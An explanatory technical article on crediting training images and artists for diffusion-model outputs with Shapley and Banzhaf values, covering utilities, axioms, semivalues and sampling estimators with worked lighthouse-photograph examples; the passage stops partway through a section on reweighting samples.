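# Shapley and Banzhaf values for attributing generated images to training data

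## What does it mean to credit a training image for a generated one?

Training data attribution traces a machine learning model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. For an image generator, that means working out how much each training image, or each artist whose pictures were used, contributed to its output. Artists may have a claim to credit or payment, and developers want to find the data behind a bad output.

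The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are two answers from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might divide what its members achieve together. Both treat pieces of training data as players in a team game and credit each player with the average difference it makes when it joins various groups of the others. Measuring a difference means training the generator without the piece of data, training it again with that piece included, and comparing the two models.

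A researcher can credit training images for one particular generated image or for the quality of everything the model produces. The larger Shapley studies of image generators mostly take the second approach. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2024) and *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) credit contributors for properties such as the overall quality or variety of a model's images. Their results do not necessarily apply to crediting contributors for a single image.

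### How a diffusion model makes an image

The generators in these studies are diffusion models, a family that includes Stable Diffusion and FLUX. To train one, a developer adds random noise to a training image, anywhere from a faint grain to total static. A neural network receives the noisy image, the noise level and, in a text-to-image model, the image's caption in numerical form, and estimates the added noise. The training program then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the squared error between the estimate and the actual noise. It repeats this many times with other images and noise levels. An image's diffusion loss is its average squared error across noise levels and random draws of noise.

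Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise determined by a number called the random seed. The network estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and the cycle repeats for 50 to 1,000 steps until a clean picture remains. A text prompt steers the estimates. The training images can affect the picture only through the network's parameters, because the program never looks up a training image during generation. Attribution is hard because the parameters mix the influence of all the training images together.

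After training, the prompt and the seed are the main sources of variation between generated images, according to *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024). So a researcher can hold both fixed, run two different models, and attribute the remaining difference to the models.

This is useful only because separately trained models mostly turn the same noise into similar pictures, though there is no obvious reason why they should. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared diffusion models with different architectures and training procedures on 10,000 shared noise samples, and repeatedly found nearly identical images. Older kinds of image generator rarely behave this way. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) reports the same agreement between models trained independently on CIFAR-10, a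 standard collection of tiny photographs, and looser agreement across releases of Stable Diffusion.

Zhang and colleagues found this agreement in two regimes: when the training set is so small that the model memorises and reproduces it, and when it is large enough that the model produces new images. A model trained on a small subset may therefore be copying its training images while the full model generalises. Some of the difference between their outputs would then reflect the change from generalising to copying, rather than whose data was left out.

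### Players, subsets and utility

A player is whatever unit receives credit. It can be one training image or all the images supplied by one contributor, which may be a person or an organisation. Lin and colleagues ran one experiment with 258 Post-Impressionist artists as players and another with 50 celebrities, each treated as the contributor of the photographs of their own face.

A subset, S, is any selection of players. Train a model on the data of those players alone, measure something about it, and the resulting number is the subset's utility, v(S). The marginal contribution of player i to the subset S is the change in utility when i's data joins:

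v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The same player can have very different marginal contributions to different subsets. Suppose a model trained on Picasso and Rembrandt scores 10 at producing a certain garden scene, and adding Monet raises the score to 16. Monet's marginal contribution to that subset is 6. If the subset already contained several other Impressionists, adding Monet might raise the score by only 1. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both average a player's marginal contributions across subsets, and differ only in the weights.

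Training is random, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and estimating v(S) from a single run can mislead. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, trained three models on each subset and averaged the results; Georgiev and colleagues trained five.

The credits also depend on the starting point, since a model trained on none of the players may still have been trained on other images. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) used Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt as players, but started from a base model already trained on the rest of a large art collection. Its credits divide up what these four painters add to that base model. The other artists in the collection get no credit because they aren't players.

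### Local and global utilities

Lin and colleagues distinguish local properties of a model, which concern one generated image, from global properties, which concern the model's output as a whole, and a utility can measure either kind.

The most common local utility reuses the diffusion loss. It measures how well a model trained on the subset removes noise added to the finished picture. A low loss means the model would plausibly produce a picture like this one.

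Wang and colleagues instead define the utility v(S) as the image's log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability density that the model trained on S assigns to the image, given the prompt if there is one. The two definitions are closely related. Exact likelihoods take a lot of computation, so Georgiev and colleagues use the diffusion loss as a substitute because it is proportional to the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

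A more direct local test is to retrain the model without certain images, generate the picture again from the same seed, and measure how much it changed. The change can be measured in raw pixels or with CLIP, a network that turns images into lists of numbers so that pictures with similar content end up close together. Zheng and colleagues ran this test on 60 generated pictures, removing 1,000 training images at a time. When they chose the 1,000 with D-TRAK, their own method for estimating influence without retraining, the median CLIP similarity between old and new pictures fell to 0.881 on a two-class portion of CIFAR-10. With an earlier method, TRAK, it fell to 0.943. They also removed 1,000 images at random as a control, which any such test needs because retraining on less data changes the picture somewhat whichever images are removed.

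The loss shows whether the retrained model could still plausibly make the picture, while same-seed distance shows whether it still does so from the same noise. The retrained model might be just as likely to make the picture as before, but from a different seed. The loss would then barely change, even though the pixel distance would be large. How much a training image contributed therefore depends on which measurement is used.

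Even a single generated image can be too coarse a unit for assigning credit, because a training image's influence can change during generation. Georgiev and colleagues scored influence separately at each denoising step. For a generated red car on a grey background, a training photo of a red car on grass had the strongest positive influence of any training image early on, while the shape of the car was forming. Later it had the strongest negative influence, possibly because of the grass. A single score for the whole process would have to combine these opposite influences.

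Global utilities need a batch of generated images and a way to grade the batch. The usual ones are:

- Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, using features from an image-recognition network. Lower is better.
- Inception Score, which is high when a classifier can tell confidently what each image shows and the batch as a whole covers many classes.
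- Aesthetic score, a model's prediction of how attractive people would find an image.
- Diversity, which Lin and colleagues measure by sorting generated faces into 20 clusters and computing the entropy of the proportions. It is highest when the faces spread evenly across the clusters.

Lu and colleagues justify the global choice by arguing that a thorough evaluation of a model has to look at its general properties, not at individual outputs. That's reasonable if the goal is to reward people for making the model better, but explaining a particular image is a different goal. In the celebrity experiment, the people who earned the most credit for diversity tended to come from the less common demographic clusters, because the model's output would be more uniform without them. That credit doesn't show whether their faces influenced any particular generated face. Likewise, an artist can raise the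 aesthetic score of a model's best images without having had any effect on a particular image.

The Shapley studies with local utilities come from the work on royalties. They include the study by Wang and colleagues and *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025), whose utility is the average log-likelihood of 20 logos generated from one prompt, which falls between a single-image measure and a global one. The players are four painters in one image experiment and four brands in the other. Four players form only 16 subsets, few enough to train a model on each.

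### Leave-one-out and the problem of duplicates

The obvious way to credit an image needs none of this averaging. Remove it from the training set, retrain, and see what changes. If N is the full set of players, the leave-one-out credit of player i is

v(N) − v(N \ {i})

This is the image's marginal contribution to a single subset, the one containing every other training image. It matches the causal question in MIT's *When AI art has no author* of what the model would have produced had it not been trained on the image. The same idea works for groups of images. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) uses the ELBO to measure how a model's behaviour on one generated sample would change if a group of images were absent from training.

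The trouble starts when two images do the same job. Let A and B be near-identical photographs of a lighthouse, and let the utility be how well the model reproduces a certain lighthouse picture:

| Training data | Utility |
|---|---|
| neither photograph | 0 |
| A only | 10 |
| B only | 10 |
| A and B | 10 |

Removing either A or B alone leaves the utility at 10, because the other is still there. Leave-one-out therefore gives both zero credit, although the model could not have made the picture without at least one of them. Considering smaller subsets as well gives each an average credit of 5, because each adds 10 to an empty training set and 0 to a set that contains the other.

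Wang and colleagues describe this case, with two copyright owners who hold nearly the same data and both receive no royalty. They add that with many data sources, each one's leave-one-out score may shrink towards zero even without duplicates. Murata and colleagues remove a whole group at once, which solves the problem of duplicates inside the group, but a copy in another group still hides the effect of removing it.

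Lin and colleagues tested leave-one-out by adding up the credits of the contributors in each of 100 held-out subsets and checking whether the totals put the subsets in the same order as the utilities of models retrained on them. A perfect match would score 100%. Leave-one-out scored about 31% with 20 contributors, −1% with 50 and 4% with 258, and the last two are indistinguishable from zero. They attribute the decline to the growing number of contributors, which is plausible, but the three experiments also used different datasets, models and utilities, and those differences could have affected the scores too.

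If the owner of photograph A wants to know whether withdrawing it would change the model's output, the zero is correct, but it is a poor measure of who made the picture possible.

### Similarity and causal contribution

Crediting the training images that look most like the generated one takes much less computation and requires no retraining. *AME* (2026) describes one such system, EKILA, which extracts local "fingerprints" from images and derives each training image's contribution from how well its fingerprints match those of the generated image.

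To say that a training image causally contributed to a generated one is to make a claim about what a different training run would have produced, and similarity between the two images does not establish that claim. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction for text. It retrieves training data that a language model represents similarly to its output, labels the result "similarity not causation", and disclaims any measure of influence. Applying the Shapley formula does not turn similarity into causal contribution. If v(S) is a resemblance score computed without training anything on S, the Shapley value is a weighted average of changes in that score.

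Similarity and influence can disagree in either direction. The training image closest to a generated picture may have several near-copies in the training set, so that removing it has no effect. An image that looks quite different may be where the network learned something about light or texture that the picture depends on. Georgiev and colleagues also found that, towards the end of denoising, the training images with the most negative influence look increasingly like the generated one. Their explanation is that the main features are settled by then, so the images that can still change the result are ones that share those features and differ in some detail. A similarity score would credit those images even though their influence on the picture was negative.

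Retraining experiments on small models support this. Georgiev and colleagues removed the top 200, 500 or 1,000 images for a given generated picture and retrained. In every case, the distribution of outputs shifted more when they chose the images by estimated influence than by CLIP or pixel similarity. Zheng and colleagues ran the subset-ranking test on single generated images from the two-class CIFAR model. Pixel and CLIP similarity scored around 5% or less, while the best version of D-TRAK scored about 26%. With global utilities, similarity gives inconsistent results. When Lin and colleagues ranked contributors by their closest pixel matches, the score was 22% for the diversity of celebrity faces and −32% for Inception Score on CIFAR images.

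Similarity provides some evidence of influence. In part of the CIFAR-10 tests by Georgiev and colleagues, pixel similarity was competitive with estimated influence, particularly at the early, noisy steps of generation. When Wang and colleagues computed Shapley credits from retrained models, the painters whose style the picture most resembled received the largest shares.

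## How do Shapley and Banzhaf values divide the credit?

Take a training set of three images. A and B are near-identical photographs of a lighthouse, and C is a photograph of a stormy sea. The utility is how well a model reproduces one generated picture, a lighthouse in a storm. Suppose that training a model on every possible subset gives these scores:

| Training data | Utility |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
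| A, or B, or both | 6 |
| C only | 1 |
| C with A, or with B, or with both | 9 |

One lighthouse photograph is as good as two. The sea photograph is worth only 1 by itself, but it adds 3 once the model has a lighthouse to go with it. Each image can join four different subsets of the others, which makes twelve marginal contributions in all:

| Image added | To nothing | To one other image | To both other images |
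|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 (to B), 8 (to C) | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 (to A), 8 (to C) | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 (to A), 3 (to B) | 3 |

Leave-one-out uses only the last column. It gives 0 to A and B and 3 to C, so all the credit goes to the image that contributes least on its own. The Shapley and Banzhaf values use the whole table.

### The two formulas

The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / binom(n − 1, |S|)

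The sum runs over every subset S of the other players. There are n players, |S| is the number of players in S, and binom(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula averages the player's marginal contributions to subsets of each size, then averages those averages. For A the averages are 6 for joining the empty set, 4 for joining one image and 0 for joining two, so its credit is 10/3, or about 3.33. B gets the same. For C the averages are 1, 3 and 3, so its credit is about 2.33. The three credits add up to 9, the utility of the full training set.

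In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If the images arrive one at a time in random order, an image's value is the average change in utility when it arrives. Three images can arrive in six orders. A comes first in two of them and adds 6 each time. In the order C, A, B it adds 8, and in the other three orders B is already there, so A adds nothing. A's average is 20/6, or 3.33 again.

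The Banzhaf value of player i is

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over the same 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets, so the Banzhaf value is the average of the player's marginal contributions. A and B each get (6 + 0 + 8 + 0)/4 = 3.5, and C gets (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.5.

| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 9 |
| Banzhaf | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 |

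The Banzhaf value comes from a dispute about voting. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf used it to show that the Nassau County board's weighted voting system was unfair, according to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) explains that a voter's power under this measure depends on how many "swings" the voter can cause. If a passed motion has a utility of 1 and a failed motion 0, a swing is a marginal contribution of 1. Replacing these ones and zeros with a model's scores gives the formula above, which *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) proposed for valuing training data.

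With two players the formulas are identical, so both give 5 to each lighthouse photograph in the earlier two-photograph example. With more players, they weight subsets differently. If there are 20 players, each one can join 524,288 subsets of the others. Most of those subsets are medium-sized, so about 83% of the Banzhaf weight falls on subsets of 7 to 12 players, compared with 30% of the Shapley weight. The leave-one-out comparison gets 5% of the Shapley weight and one part in 524,288 of the Banzhaf weight. Training half a million image generators is impractical, so researchers estimate both values from a sample of subsets.

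### The four axioms

To justify his choice of average, Lloyd Shapley set out three axioms in *A value for n-person games* (1953) that any acceptable division should meet, and showed that only one formula meets them all. The literature on training data usually lists four axioms, because one of Shapley's covers both efficiency and the treatment of players who add nothing.

Symmetry requires equal credit for interchangeable players. A and B are interchangeable because swapping one for the other leaves the utility of every subset unchanged. Two photographs that look very different must also get equal credit if they have the same effect in every subset.

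Under the dummy player axiom, a player that adds the same amount to every subset must get that amount as credit. An image that adds nothing to any subset therefore gets zero. Leave-one-out gives A and B zero on much weaker grounds, because each adds nothing to one particular subset.

Linearity requires that if a researcher scores a model on two generated pictures and uses the total score as the utility, each training image's credit equals the sum of its credits for the two pictures. Doubling the utility must also double every credit.

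The efficiency axiom requires the credits to add up to the utility of the full training set minus the utility of the empty subset. Many statements of the axiom leave out the subtraction because game theorists usually set the utility of the empty subset to zero. An image generator may have a non-zero score before it is trained on any player's data, so Lin and colleagues subtract the score of the untrained model.

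### Why only the Shapley value meets all four

The uniqueness proof is short enough to work through with the three images. Alone, A is worth 6, B is worth 6 and C is worth 1. A and B together are worth 6, which is 6 less than the sum of their separate scores, so the pair has a joint effect of −6. A and C together are worth 9, which is 2 more than the sum of their separate scores, so their joint effect is +2. The joint effect of B and C is also +2. The separate scores and pair effects add up to 6 + 6 + 1 − 6 + 2 + 2 = 11, but the full set is worth 9, so the trio has a joint effect of −2.

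Each of these amounts can be treated as a small game of its own, in which the amount appears only when the whole group is present. Anyone outside the group is a dummy player and gets zero. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and efficiency makes the shares add up to the full amount. Linearity then allows the shares from the separate games to be added together. For A this gives

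6 − 6/2 + 2/2 − 2/3 = 3.33

The axioms determine every step, and any table of utilities can be broken down into group effects in this way, so no other formula can satisfy all four axioms.

The Banzhaf value splits the effects of single images and pairs the same way the Shapley value does, but it gives each member of a trio a quarter of the joint effect instead of a third. In general, each member of a group of k players gets 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ of the group's joint effect. In the three-image game, the Banzhaf value assigns only −1.5 of the trio's −2, so the credits add up to 9.5 instead of 9. The total can also fall short. If the picture needed all three images, with a utility of 9 for the full set and 0 for anything less, the Shapley value would give each image 3 and the Banzhaf value would give each 2.25, leaving 2.25 unassigned.

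### Semivalues

The Banzhaf value satisfies symmetry, dummy player and linearity, but not efficiency. In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) identified the rules that satisfy those three axioms and monotonicity, which requires that nobody's credit be negative if adding players never lowers the utility. These rules are the semivalues, and each is a weighted average of marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on subset size.

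Their theorem also gives a single recipe for every semivalue that works consistently for any number of players. Pick a probability t, include each of the other players independently with probability t, and record player i's marginal contribution to the resulting subset. The semivalue is the long-run average, and the only choice is how to pick t:

- Leave-one-out fixes t at 1, so everyone else is always present.
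- The Banzhaf value fixes t at one half, so a coin toss decides whether each other player is present.
- The Shapley value draws a new t each time, with all numbers between 0 and 1 equally likely. It is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency.

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *Beta Shapley*, draw t from a beta distribution, which can favour low or high values. They recommend favouring low values, and hence small subsets. In their tests, classifiers learned from 200 examples, a tenth of them mislabelled. The marginal contributions of mislabelled and correct examples differed clearly in small subsets, but overlapped in subsets of more than about 150 examples. This is a good reason to favour small subsets when looking for labelling errors, but a weaker one when crediting images, because a model trained on very few images may copy them.

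Whether giving up efficiency matters depends on the use. Kwon and Zou consider the axiom inessential in machine learning, since multiplying every credit by the same positive number changes the total but not the ranking, and the ranking is enough to find bad data. Wang and Jia add that a utility such as test accuracy often has no direct connection to money. Lin and colleagues agree that finding bad data doesn't require efficiency, but they want it where credit determines payment, so that the credits account for all of the model's performance. Similarly, Dubey and colleagues had earlier considered efficiency natural for fair division, but they were interested in describing a player's prospects in a particular role.

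Rescaling the Banzhaf credits restores efficiency but breaks linearity. Multiplying them by 9/9.5 makes them add up to 9, giving roughly 3.32, 3.32 and 2.37. But the multiplier depends on the utility, so the rescaled credits for two pictures generally don't add up to the rescaled credits for the pair. The uniqueness result means that any efficient method other than Shapley must break at least one of Shapley's other properties.

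### From games to training data

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied the Shapley value to training data in *What is your data worth?* (2019), which appeared at a conference that year as *Data Shapley*. *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia and colleagues, 2019) did the same in parallel, and *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits both papers with pioneering the approach.

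Ghorbani and Zou studied predictive models, not image generators. In one of their examples, a model learns to diagnose heart disease from the records of 1,000 patients, and they ask how much credit each patient should receive. Each patient, or each organisation supplying a group of records, is a player. The utility is the trained model's performance on test data. A player's value therefore depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the other players' data, and Ghorbani and Zou stress that no piece of data has a universal value.

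An image's Shapley value can depend heavily on other people's data. If a third near-copy of the lighthouse photograph joined the three-image game, and again made no difference where A or B was already present, A's Shapley value would fall from 3.33 to 2.17, even though A itself had not changed. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) calls the reliance on one fixed dataset a fundamental limitation, and studies an alternative that averages a data point's value over many datasets drawn from the same source. This alternative is useful for estimating what a kind of data is worth in general, but the fixed dataset is the relevant one for a generator that has already learned from a particular collection.

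Ghorbani and Zou also overstate what the axioms prove. They state that any method meeting three conditions must be the Shapley value up to a constant multiple. The conditions are symmetry, zero credit for data that never changes the utility, and additivity (the part of linearity about sums). Without efficiency this is false, and the three-image game is a counterexample. The Banzhaf value meets all three conditions, but A's credit is 10/7 of C's under Shapley and 7/5 of C's under Banzhaf, so no constant turns one set of credits into the other.

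Leave-one-out also meets them, although Ghorbani and Zou say it doesn't and reject it for that reason. Wang and Jia correctly class it as a semivalue. Objections to leave-one-out have to be based on its results, such as the zeros it gives A and B, or on its lack of efficiency.

### What negative credit means

A player has negative credit when adding its data lowers the utility on average. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data that 22 health centres supplied to UK Biobank, a large British medical database, for training a model to predict colon cancer. The Nottingham centre's value was noticeably negative. They attribute this to age, which was the strongest predictor of a diagnosis in the full dataset but did not differ significantly between diagnosed and healthy patients in Nottingham. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Nottingham has far fewer patients than the full dataset, so a real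 age difference there could easily fail to reach significance.

Low credit can also reveal damaged data. In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou added random noise to a tenth of 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish. As they added more noise, the value of the noisy photographs fell further below that of the clean ones.

A training image may receive negative credit for reasons unrelated to its quality. An excellent photograph of a desert could make an image generator slightly worse at producing a lighthouse in a storm but make its overall output more varied, so the photograph would get negative credit for the lighthouse picture and positive credit for diversity. The sign also depends on whether higher or lower scores are better. Lower is better for both diffusion loss and FID, so a researcher who uses either as the utility without reversing its sign will give negative credit to the most helpful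 images.

Deleting an image with negative credit from the full training set can make the results worse. Suppose an image in a three-player game has average marginal contributions of −4, −1 and +1 to subsets of zero, one and two other players. Its Shapley value is the mean of these, −1.33, but removing it from the full set would lower the utility by 1, because the image does harm only when there is little other data.

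### How far the axioms carry over to image generators

The axioms apply only after someone has chosen a utility, and that choice can decide which image gets the most credit. Suppose a second researcher examines the same eight models in the three-image game but reports the square of each score. The utilities become 0, 36, 1 and 81, and the subsets keep the same order from worst to best. The Shapley values still satisfy all four axioms, but they are now 25.3 for A, 25.3 for B and 30.3 for C, so the sea photograph gets more credit than either lighthouse. The Banzhaf values become 29, 29 and 34, with the same change in order.

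The same can happen with real measures such as likelihood and log-likelihood. They always rise and fall together, but one is a nonlinear function of the other, so they can rank contributors differently. Linearity gives some reason to prefer log-likelihood. The log-likelihood of several independently generated pictures is the sum of their log-likelihoods, so an artist's credit for the group is the sum of the artist's credits for each picture. Likelihoods multiply instead, so credits based on them don't add up in this way.

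Linearity is also convenient for the predictive models that Ghorbani and Zou had in mind, where the test score is usually a sum over test examples. Some utilities for image generators have the same form. Lee and colleagues use the average log-likelihood of 20 logos, so a brand's credit is the average of its credits for the 20 logos. The Shapley value of FID still obeys linearity, but FID is a single score for a whole batch and can't be broken down into scores for single images, so a contributor's credit can't be divided among the images either.

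Randomness in training causes a more practical problem. The axioms apply to exact utilities, but Lu and colleagues define utility as the score of a model from a random training run. Two interchangeable photographs would almost certainly get slightly different measured credits, and an image with no real effect would rarely get exactly zero. If a researcher redefined the utility as the expected score over all possible training runs, the axioms would hold for the true averages. But Wang and Jia point out that estimating those averages accurately means training on the same subset several times, which takes much more computation. They propose using the Banzhaf value, whose rankings they found less sensitive to noisy scores.

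Shapley's original theory also assumes that utility is objective and transferable, meaning that players can pass it to one another like money. Artists can't transfer points of aesthetic score, so someone has to decide how much money a point is worth before anyone can pay them according to their credits. The axioms don't determine that amount.

Papers on data attribution often call the Shapley value fair, and Lin and colleagues describe the four conditions as "axioms of fairness". Here, "fair" means only that the axioms hold for the chosen utility. Suppose B is an unauthorised copy of A, made by someone who never visited the lighthouse. The two images have the same effect on the model, so symmetry requires the copyist to get the same credit as the photographer.

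## How are the values estimated from a sample of subsets?

Calculating either value exactly requires the utility of every subset, and n players form 2ⁿ subsets. The three-image game needed eight models, but the 258 artists in the experiment by Lin and colleagues would need more than 10⁷⁷. Leaving out even one subset makes the result an estimate, because both formulas give every subset some weight and nobody can be sure how a model will score without training it.

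Researchers estimate the values from a sample of subsets. Because training takes most of the computation, they usually compare estimators by how accurate the values are after training a given number of models.

### Adding players in random order

Ghorbani and Zou estimate Shapley values by permutation sampling. They put the players in a random order, train a model on the first player, then on the first two, and so on, and record how much each added player changes the utility. One pass gives every player one marginal contribution. They repeat this with new random orders and average each player's marginal contributions until the averages stabilize.

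Two random orders for the three-image game might be B, C, A and C, A, B:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Estimate (average) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Exact Shapley value | 3.33 | 3.33 | 2.33 |

The estimates add up to 9, as the exact values do. This is true for any sample of orders, because the changes within each order add up to the utility of the full set minus that of the empty set. Symmetry, however, holds only on average. A and B are interchangeable, but A gets more credit here because it happened to come after C and before B.

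These two orders took five trained models: B, BC, C, AC and ABC. With more players, two random orders rarely share any subset except the empty and full ones, so each new order usually takes n − 1 new models. For 258 artists, that is 257 new models for one marginal contribution per artist.

Ghorbani and Zou avoid some of the training by truncation, reasoning that one more training example usually matters less as the dataset grows. They first measure the utility of the full set. Once the players added so far bring the utility within a chosen tolerance of the full set's, the algorithm stops training and records a marginal contribution of zero for each remaining player in the order. They choose the tolerance by resampling the test data to see how much the score varies by chance.

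Truncation biases the estimates against players who add something late. Suppose the tolerance in the three-image game is 3.5. Either lighthouse photograph alone scores 6, which is within 3.5 of the full set's 9, so the algorithm always stops before measuring what C adds to a lighthouse. As the algorithm samples more orders, C's estimate approaches 0.33 instead of 2.33. A and B still get their correct 3.33, so the total falls to 7. A tolerance this large is unrealistic, but an artist whose unusual work adds a little variety to an already good model could lose credit in the same way.

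Ghorbani and Zou compared their estimates with exact Shapley values on synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 points and found correlations of 98.4% to 99.5%. In another test, they stopped each order after a quarter of the data, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of about 0.8 with the untruncated one. These tests added individual data points to a classifier's training set. Adding a contributor's whole collection to an image generator's training set is a larger change, so there is less reason to expect late contributions to be negligible.

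### Fitting a regression to the sampled subsets

Lin and colleagues use KernelSHAP, a method that researchers first used to credit the input features behind a model's prediction. It treats the utility as if it were a simple sum, in which each player i adds a fixed amount βᵢ whenever it is present. Given M sampled subsets S₁ to S_M, it chooses the amounts that

minimise (1/M) Σⱼ [v(∅) + Σ_{i ∈ Sⱼ} βᵢ − v(Sⱼ)]²

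subject to Σᵢ βᵢ = v(N) − v(∅)

The first line is ordinary least squares: it makes the predicted utilities as close as possible to the measured ones. The second line is the efficiency axiom, imposed as a constraint. The empty and full sets enter only through v(∅) and v(N), and the method draws each of the other subsets with probability proportional to

(n − 1) / [binom(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

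This favours very small and very large subsets. With 20 players, about 30% of the draws contain either a single player or all but one, and only 3% contain exactly 10.

Under this sampling distribution, the best-fitting amounts are exactly the Shapley values, even though a model's utility isn't a sum of fixed amounts. In the three-image game, the six subsets other than the empty and full ones are equally likely, and fitting the regression to all six gives the Shapley values of 3.33, 3.33 and 2.33. These values predict utility poorly. For example, they imply that a model trained on A alone would score 3.33, when it scores 6.

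With a smaller sample of subsets, the values are only estimates. Fitting the regression to the subsets A, AC, B and C gives 5.6 for A, 2.8 for B and 0.6 for C. These add up to 9 because the regression is constrained to that total, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual credits are accurate.

KernelSHAP can use each trained model to adjust every player's credit, whereas each step of permutation sampling gives information about only one player. Lin and colleagues don't bound the sampling error. They prove bounds on the error from their faster substitute for retraining, but the proof assumes that the Shapley values are calculated from all the subsets.

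### One trained model for every player's Banzhaf value

Simple Monte Carlo estimation of a Banzhaf value involves picking a player, including each of the others with a coin toss, and training one model with the player and one without. Each pair of models gives information about only one player.

Wang and Jia get much more out of each model. They toss a coin for every player, train a model on those that come up heads, and repeat. The estimate for player i is then

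(mean utility of the sampled subsets with i) − (mean utility of the sampled subsets without i)

They call this maximum sample reuse, because every trained model counts towards every player's estimate. Suppose the coin tosses produce the subsets A, AC, B and C, with utilities of 6, 9, 6 and 1:

| Image | Mean with it | Mean without it | Estimate | Exact Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 (A, AC) | 3.5 (B, C) | 4 | 3.5 |
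| B | 6 (B) | 5.33 (A, AC, C) | 0.67 | 3.5 |
| C | 5 (AC, C) | 6 (A, B) | −1 | 2.5 |

The model trained on AC appears in all three rows because it provides evidence about what happens when A is present, when B is absent and when C is present. The method resembles a medical trial that tests several drugs at once, with a separate coin toss to decide whether each patient gets each drug. The same patient can be in the treatment group for one drug and the control group for another. Here, a separate coin toss decides whether each player is in a subset. Because the tosses are independent, the subsets with C and those without it contain the other players equally often in the long run, so the difference in their means is due to C.

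Four subsets are too few for a reliable estimate. Both of the subsets without C happened to contain a lighthouse photograph, while only one of the two with C did. C therefore appears to make the model worse, although it improves every subset it joins. Using all eight subsets would remove this imbalance and give the exact values.

The same subtraction doesn't work for the Shapley value. Shapley sampling draws a new inclusion probability t for each subset, so a subset that contains C probably came from a high t and tends to contain the other players too. Subtracting the means would therefore credit C with some of the other players' effect. In the three-image game, the estimate for C would be 4.67 instead of 2.33, even with an unlimited number of samples.

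Wang and Jia prove that no other sampling distribution avoids this problem. Weighting each utility can correct for it, but the weights for the Shapley value include binomial coefficients that make the calculation numerically unstable when there are many players. Wang and Jia therefore describe efficient sample reuse as a unique advantage of the Banzhaf value. It is unique when the estimator is a plain difference of two means, but KernelSHAP also reuses every model, and later work introduced a stable way to reuse them with averages.

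### How many models do the error bounds require?

Wang and Jia give bounds for two measures of error. The ℓ∞ error is the largest error in any one player's credit. The ℓ₂ error is the square root of the sum of all the players' squared errors, so it is at least as large. With utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, the following numbers of models are enough to keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

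| Banzhaf estimator | ℓ∞ error | ℓ₂ error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Monte Carlo | O((n/ε²) log(n/δ)) | O((n²/ε²) log(n/δ)) |
| Maximum sample reuse | O((1/ε²) log(n/δ)) | O((n/ε²) log(n/δ)) |

The O means the formula leaves out a constant multiplier. Reusing every model saves a factor of n under either measure. Ghorbani and Zou cite earlier work for the error of permutation sampling. Wang and Jia's argument for simple Monte Carlo also applies to permutation sampling, and gives the same rates as the first row of the table.

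With the constants from Wang and Jia's proof, keeping every Banzhaf credit within 0.05 of its true value with 95% probability takes about 97,000 models for 20 players and 130,000 for 258. The second figure is only a third higher, but credits usually shrink as the number of players grows, so the same error matters more. If the credits of 258 artists add up to about 1, the average is 0.004, and an error of 0.05 would be more than 12 times the average. Reducing the tolerance to 0.004 raises the requirement to more than 20 million models.

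These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error is usually much smaller. Wang and Jia also prove a lower bound on the number of models that any Banzhaf estimator needs. This bound grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², and they call their estimator close to optimal. In practice, the lower bound is still far below the number of models their guarantee requires. At a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, it is nine models.

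Wang and Jia tested sample reuse on ten synthetic data points, few enough to calculate exact Banzhaf values, and found that it reduced the error much faster than simple Monte Carlo did. They then compared sample reuse with two Shapley estimators on the MNIST handwritten digits, where its ranking of the training data stabilized with fewer samples. This is weaker evidence, because they compared each ranking only with the previous one from the same estimator, and a ranking can stop changing before it is accurate.

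### Reweighting one sample for many semivalues

A researcher who has trained hundreds of models may want to use them to estimate both Shapley and Banzhaf values. The simplest approach is to draw subsets for one value and reweight them for the other, but this can greatly amplify the error. If a coin toss decides whether to include each of 24 players, the tosses almost never produce the empty subset or a subset with only one player. The Shapley value gives these subsets a lot of weight, so if one does turn up, its utility has to be multiplied by hundreds of thousands.

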